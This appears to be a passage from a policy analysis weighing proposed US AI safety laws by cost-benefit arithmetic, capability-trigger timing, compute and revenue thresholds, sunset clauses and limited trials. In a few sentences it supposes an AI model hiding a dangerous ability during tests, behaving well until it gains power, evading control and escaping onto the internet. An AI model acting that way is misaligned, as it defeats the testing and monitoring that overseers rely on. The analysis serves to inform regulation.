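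Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. This delay would lose 15% of the benefit if the danger is spread evenly over ten years, and half of it if half the danger comes in the first 18 months. The second case is plausible because some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor without help as early as summer 2027.

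The Sanders and Casar bill is the most costly. It would create a new Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters and found that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Public support makes a halt easier to maintain in the United States, but it does not stop development abroad.

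### When a cheap rule beats a costly one

Suppose one rule costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk, while another costs $15 trillion and removes 30%. The table shows each rule's net benefit, r × p × L − C.

| Chance that a catastrophe kills every American | Cheap rule | Costly rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.16 trillion | −$9.9 trillion |
| 1% | $0.33 trillion | −$4.8 trillion |
| 2% | $0.67 trillion | $5.4 trillion |
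| 5% | $1.7 trillion | $36 trillion |

The costly rule is better when

p > (C₂ − C₁) / ((r₂ − r₁) × L),

where the subscript 1 marks the cheap rule and 2 the costly one. Here that is about 1.5%. Below it, the cheap rule wins despite removing so little of the risk. Above it, the cheap rule still returns far more per dollar, $170 against $3.40 at a 5% risk, but it leaves too much danger in place to be the better choice.

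Uncertainty about r, the share of the risk a rule would remove, favors the cheap rule, which has more room for error. If development moved abroad and the costly rule removed only 5% of the risk, it would be worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 8.8%. If the cheap rule turned out to be ten times less effective than expected, it would still be worthwhile at any risk above 0.3%. But a rule that removed none of the risk would not be worthwhile, however little it cost.

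A government can usually adopt a cheap rule now and add a costly one later, but this fails if the cheap rule makes the costly one harder to pass. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the cheap rule would do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of getting the costly one by more than about five percentage points. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects to a bill that Anthropic drafted because he fears it could prevent stronger regulation.

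### Designs meant to limit both errors

Some rules require little until a model shows a dangerous ability. This spares harmless models, but the trigger has to come early enough for safeguards to be ready before the ability becomes dangerous. If the ability doubles every four months, companies test for it every three months, and safeguards take six months to build, the trigger has to come nine months before the danger. If m is the doubling time and w the warning needed, both in months, the trigger should be at 2^(−w/m) of the dangerous level, which here is 21%. If AI starts improving itself and the ability doubles every month, the trigger has to be at 0.2%, which nearly every model might exceed. A trigger at any level fails if a model hides the ability during tests.

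Anthropic's draft bill would let the government intervene only much later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control. These conditions would prevent officials from blocking models over vague fears. But if a model behaved well until it had enough power, officials might be unable to prove that the risk was imminent until it was too late to stop the model.

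Thresholds based on company size or computing power protect small firms, but a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. The investor David Sacks objects that the draft's threshold of 10^25 training operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold could also miss dangerous models. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a dangerous model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years, and a small company could build it without crossing California's threshold. A regulator could update the number every year or combine it with a test of what the model can do.

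Revenue thresholds leave a similar gap, since a company with billions from investors and no sales could train a very capable model. The July FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by placing some duties on all frontier developers and more on larger ones.

An expiry date can also limit the harm from a law that displaces better ones. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But if a safety rule lapsed too early, Congress might not act again until after a disaster. The Sanders and Casar pause would instead last until a regulator exists. A needless halt could continue for years if Congress never agreed on a regulator, or the halt could end with the danger unchanged if Congress quickly created a weak one.

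Limited trials, like the two-stage approval in the economic models, let people find faults before general release, but they work badly for rare faults. If a model does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A longer trial would be more likely to reveal the fault, but if the fault is an escape onto the internet, as in AISI's test, the trial itself could cause the harm. AISI's tighter internet controls and live monitoring are therefore as important to a trial as the number of users.
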